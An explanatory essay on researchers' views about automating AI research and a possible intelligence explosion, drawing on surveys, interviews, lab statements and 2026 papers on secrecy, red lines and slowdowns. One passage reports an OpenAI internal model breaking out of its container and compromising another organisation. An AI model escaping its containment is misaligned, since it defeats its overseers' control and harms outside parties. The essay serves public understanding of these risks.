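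The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When both groups assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts put the chance above 50% only under the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

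The higher figure fits quite well with the answers to the argument question, where respondents also assume that AI does the research but are asked about a much larger speed-up. But it can't confirm the survey's result, because METR's sample was very small, only five of the eight experts had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning, and a threefold speed-up is much smaller than a tenfold one.

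More evidence may not resolve the disagreement. According to Toner and colleagues, each side can explain away evidence that the other finds convincing. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software around the model. Workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible, but reached no consensus on whether AI progress would speed up or level off.

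### Why "about even" is not the chance of an explosion

A respondent who chooses "about even" is judging an argument about what would happen if AI did nearly all research and development. The chance of an explosion by this route also depends on whether AI ever does that much of the work, so the two probabilities have to be multiplied. Someone who gave the argument a 44% chance of being right, and the condition a 60% chance of being met, would put the chance of an explosion by this route at about 26%.

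The argument is also only that the feedback loop "could" make progress ten times faster, so someone might agree with it but expect regulation or a shortage of chips to prevent the speedup. And because the argument contains two claims, a respondent who was sure that AI would speed up progress, but not tenfold, might have chosen the middle answer as a compromise. Grace and colleagues cautiously conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion but gave it substantial credence.

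## Where researchers divide, and what they think should be done

Researchers at frontier labs mostly see a clear path to automating AI research, while those at universities more often see major obstacles. The main evidence for this is a set of 25 interviews from August and September 2025, which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people. Of the 25 who agreed, seven worked at frontier labs and four had done so previously. Nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students), three worked elsewhere in industry, and two for non-profits.

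Most of the 25 researchers already had some connection with the subject. Field and colleagues found seven by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI, and on related terms. They found eight through conference workshops and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The interviewers also asked for people who might disagree, which probably brought in more sceptics. But researchers who had never thought about an intelligence explosion were unlikely to be included, so the counts below describe these 25 people and not the field.

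The counts also depend on how Field sorted the answers. He alone read the transcripts and drew up the categories, and for the charts he had the AI model Claude assign each person a position. Field and colleagues did not check whether a second reader would have sorted the transcripts the same way.

### Why sceptics still worry

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen voiced doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both.

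In 18 transcripts, researchers worried that automated research would make every other danger from AI worse, and in 17 that institutions would adapt too slowly. Neither problem requires an intelligence explosion, since AI progress at two or three times the current pace could cause both. The interviewers also asked only about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which is far less than doing a researcher's whole job.

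Only two interviewees clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that the dispute is over the word "recursive". The interviewees accepted that AI can help improve AI, but disagreed about whether the improvements would build on each other in a runaway process.

Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the former to be harder to automate. This agrees with Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, in which all eight researchers expected automation to come through engineering.

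Two of the 25 thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce ideas in large numbers. A PhD student said this might stay hard because models tend to learn what is typical of their data, and most research ideas are mediocre. Even people with decades of experience, the student said, struggle to pick out the few that matter enormously. Field adds that there are no correct answers to train a model on, since nobody knows which ideas are good until long afterwards.

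A frontier lab researcher also thought judgement was decisive, but was more optimistic about AI's abilities. The researcher said that once a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models could not do until recently, human time would no longer hold back progress. Another researcher, at a large technology company, said the two views would move closer together with a test of whether models get better at judging research ideas in areas they were not trained on.

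### The labs and the universities

Of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most of the frontier lab researchers expected this, while the academics' views varied more. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected change to be gradual, with no single day when somebody gets self-improvement working.

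Each side has an explanation for the other's views. People from the labs said they had seen for themselves how fast AI was improving. A former lab researcher recalled that people's objections from two and four years earlier had turned out to be false. All the interviewees at frontier labs said people at work regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. One of these interviewees thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

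Academics partly agreed with that description of academia. A professor called scepticism part of the culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But the sceptics pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors instead of reviewers. People at the labs said the divide also exists because believers often leave academia to join them.

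This last explanation would produce a divide even if working at a lab taught nobody anything. If first-hand experience were the main cause, people who had left the labs should still see a clear path, but their views were mixed. This is only weak evidence against the labs' explanation, because the group had just four people and some may have left because they disagreed.

In the much larger 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents in industry and academia gave similar median answers about how good or bad the outcome of HLMI would be. However, the survey counts any company that employs AI researchers as "industry", so the industry median may not show what frontier lab staff think. People who agree about what HLMI would do to the world can also disagree about how soon it will arrive, or whether AI research would speed up explosively on the way. A better test would compare frontier lab staff with academics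 on the survey's three explosion questions, but each received only about 300 answers, and few would come from the labs.

Industry and academia do differ on other matters. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which 25% of industry respondents thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and even more likely to want the creator's explicit permission. This difference fits the sceptics' point about incentives, since industry researchers' employers benefit from free data. In the same survey, people who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. But many of Field's interviewees who expected AI to take over AI research were worried.

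### Would labs keep their best AI researchers secret?

Field and colleagues give two figures for how many interviewees expected secrecy. In the abstract, they report that 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the body of the paper, they count 20 people who clearly addressed what labs would do with AI capable of research. Ten expected labs to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

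The 17 cannot come from counting all six conditional answers as predictions of secrecy, because that would give 16. It may come from a broader reading of the transcripts, since it includes AI that is merely good at coding and AI that governments keep for themselves. Field and colleagues do not explain the figure, and Field's essay uses the ten, four and six. It is therefore safer to say that half of those who gave a clear answer predicted secrecy. The abstract is also unreliable about the concentration of power, which it lists among the most frequent concerns although only six transcripts mention it.

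The main argument for secrecy, made in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also help the lab's competitors. In 10 interviews, people said that a lab has a limited number of chips, and that chips serving customers can't be used for research. A former lab researcher said, as an example, that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. If AI systems could do research that cheaply, a lab would earn more by using them than by selling access.

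Ten interviewees, however, thought labs would need the income. A startup founder said labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see revenue grow. Seven interviewees expected governments to step in. Three doubted that labs could keep such a secret, since employees change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries.

A PhD student said labs could do both by keeping the largest model and selling smaller, cheaper ones trained to imitate it. By August 2026, Field thought it was becoming normal for companies and governments to keep their most powerful models to themselves. He cited an OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that had broken out of its container that July and compromised another organisation.

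### Red lines and transparency

The interviewers also asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One example was a treaty barring AI from copying or improving itself autonomously. Interviewees were split on whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems with them.

The first difficulty is choosing the limit. One based on a particular test score is easy to enforce, but the score may not show whether a model is dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the actual worry, but nobody knows how to measure it. One interviewee noted that even a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, does some optimising of its own. Enforcement is also a problem, and some thought that checking on every developer would take an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

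Others worried about timing. A frontier lab researcher suspected that AI might cross a limit set today without much happening, in which case the ban would have blocked useful work with no benefit. A former lab researcher compared red lines to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Their appeal is that they are too crude for a company to argue its way around.

Transparency was more popular than fixed thresholds, though it is unclear by how much. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all the interviewees favoured transparency, and Field calls the agreement universal in his essay. In the body of the paper, five interviewees clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. These accounts are compatible because a person can favour both, but only those five expressed a preference between the two. The most common proposals were to require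 labs to report how far they had automated their research, and to give outsiders more information about the models labs use internally.

Field's own recommendations go further. He wants the US Congress to question lab leaders and senior researchers under oath, and the government to run its own test of how long a task AI can complete. He also suggests regular anonymous interviews with lab researchers, which would give officials information they can't get from company announcements or occasional surveys.

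### Slowing down

Reports help only if somebody can act on them, and the labs say they cannot easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a standard problem in game theory. Each lab does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, even though all of them might prefer that everyone slow down.

Whether the labs are in this position depends on what they expect to happen. If being first brings a large advantage and the danger is small, each will go ahead. If self-improving AI would probably be a disaster for everyone, including the lab that started it, no lab gains by being first, and each needs to convince its rivals of the danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the choice facing two such parties. He also argues that there is not yet a clear framework for thinking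 about the likely outcomes, so nobody can say with much confidence which of these situations the labs are in.

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to back international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone could therefore sign without wanting a slowdown now.

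The signers' comments show that people with quite different views could sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and thought that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he later called racing ahead at all costs absurd, given the stakes.

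The list cannot measure opinion even within the labs, because it records only support. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy, or never seen the statement. When akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, copied the list, it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic is far smaller than Google, so its larger count may reflect differences in what staff believe, how the statement spread, or how safe people felt signing. About a quarter of the signers were anonymous. The list also leaves out academics, the more sceptical group in the interviews.

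In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This suggests that support for a slowdown extends beyond a few campaigners. But "slowing or stopping" covers everything from a modest delay to a complete halt, and the size of the majority depends on who was invited and what other answers they could choose. The figure is also about frontier AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of these researchers expect AI to improve itself.

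### Two positions from autumn 2026

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should urgently prepare for one. The paper's 22 authors include Pachocki and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as a philosopher and an economist. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published that November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also call AI transformative, but they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly its effects arrive.

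Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements, because a lab can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips take years. Their main calculation uses r, roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

The estimates of r they cite for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, each doubling in efficiency takes roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much work as the one before, which is less than the twofold increase that would keep progress steady. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

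Those are large conditions, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge them. The data behind r are limited. Nobody knows whether experiments need more computing power in proportion to the size of the largest models. If they do, the available evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. There are also no good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. So the paper does not settle two doubts that many of Field's interviewees raised, about computing power and about whether AI can come up with good research ideas. Olson (2026) wrote at one point in his coverage of the paper, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, that self-improving models "will" cause an explosion, but he also reported that the authors consider it far from certain.

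Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Fifteen of Field's interviewees drew a similar distinction between carrying out ideas and having them. If the gap persists, AI could do most of a lab's work while people still choose the direction of research.

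The two groups' recommendations overlap more than their forecasts. Kapoor and his co-authors want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Chan and colleagues also want society to prepare, but they add compulsory reporting by labs and ways to steer or constrain an explosion. They want these measures in place beforehand because they think normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion began. These extra measures make sense only if progress could accelerate within months.

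Chan and colleagues do cite evidence that automation is moving quickly. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. How far this counts against the other view depends on what work the 26% includes. The remaining tasks could take much longer to automate if it is mostly coding and other work that a computer can check. But if it includes deciding which experiments to run, automation of open-ended work is already catching up with automation of checkable work in at least one lab.
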